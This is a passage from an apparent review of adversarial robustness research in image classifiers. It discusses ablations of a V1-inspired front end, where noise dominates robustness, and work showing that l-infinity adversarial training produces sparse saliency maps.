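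Dapello and colleagues then removed or altered six components, one at a time, and trained each version with three seeds. The table gives the change in percentage points. "Corrupted" means images with ordinary damage such as blur or fog.

| Component removed or altered | White-box attacks | Corrupted images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter mix measured in monkeys | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Filters for fine detail | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
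| Filters for coarse detail | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| Noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Noise contributes far more to accuracy under attack than any other component, but it slightly reduces accuracy on clean and corrupted images. The changes in accuracy under attack from the separate ablations add up to a loss of 42.1 points, more than the 34.7 points gained from the whole front end, so at least some components must interact.

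To measure how noise interacts with the front end's filters, Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise to an ordinary ResNet-50. They scored each network by averaging its accuracy under attack and its accuracy on corrupted images. The full front end raised this score by 18.0 points, from 27.6% to 45.6%. Without noise, it raised the score by only about 3.4 points, so noise contributed the other 14.6. In the ordinary network, noise contributed less than half as much. The interaction is therefore more than 7.3 points, and the gain cannot be attributed to the noise or the filters alone.

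The noise could make the network learn more robust features or just confuse the attacker. To separate these effects, Dapello and colleagues also tested the network trained with noise after switching the noise off during both the attack and the final prediction. The network kept more than half of its gain in white-box accuracy. Because the attacker's gradients are no longer random without noise at test time, this is good evidence that training with noise changed what the later layers learned.

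The attack on the noisy version averaged ten gradients at each step. More steps made the attack stronger, and accuracy eventually fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. Ten gradients may still be too few, in which case the results somewhat overstate how much noise during testing contributes to robustness.

The results for components with smaller effects may not carry over to other data. Replacing the measured filter mix with a uniform one lowered accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images by 1.1 points, or about 3% of the original figure. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports a relative fall of 8.72% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset. A later V1 model, in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), leaves out the noise, which was the component that mattered most under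 attack, so its results provide little evidence about the noise's effect.

### Cause or by-product?

Robust networks often share some property that ordinary networks lack, but that property may not be the source of their robustness. Sparse input gradients are one example. In adversarially trained image classifiers, most pixels have almost no influence on the loss, and the rest tend to outline the object.

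Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, show that adversarial training can itself produce sparse saliency maps. Training against l-infinity attacks implicitly penalises the l1 norm of the gradient, which favours gradients with many entries at or near zero. They prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the network and dataset grow and the attack budget shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects a classifier that is as accurate as possible on clean data and, among those, favours one with a small average l1 gradient norm and low complexity. The proof covers a close relative of adversarial training, similar to TRADES, rather than the standard method.

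Lunk and colleagues found the same pattern in deeper networks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several attack budgets and five seeds, and also examined existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. Training with larger attack budgets gave sparser gradients. Even a small budget that barely changed clean accuracy made the gradients sparser than ordinary training did.

Two ablations narrow down the cause. Neither stronger weight decay nor adversarial training against l2 attacks made the gradients sparser. The l2 result fits the theory, because training against l2 attacks penalises the l2 norm of the gradient, which can be just as small when the gradient is spread over many pixels. Since this training still succeeded, sparse gradients are not necessary for every kind of robustness.

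Sparse gradients could still contribute to l-infinity robustness, since they are one way to keep the l1 norm small. Testing this requires changing the sparsity directly. Researchers could train a network to have sparse gradients without attacking it, or train against l-infinity attacks while preventing the gradients from becoming sparse, and compare robust accuracy at equal l1 norms. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in their green-channel experiment, and the extra penalty did not improve robustness.
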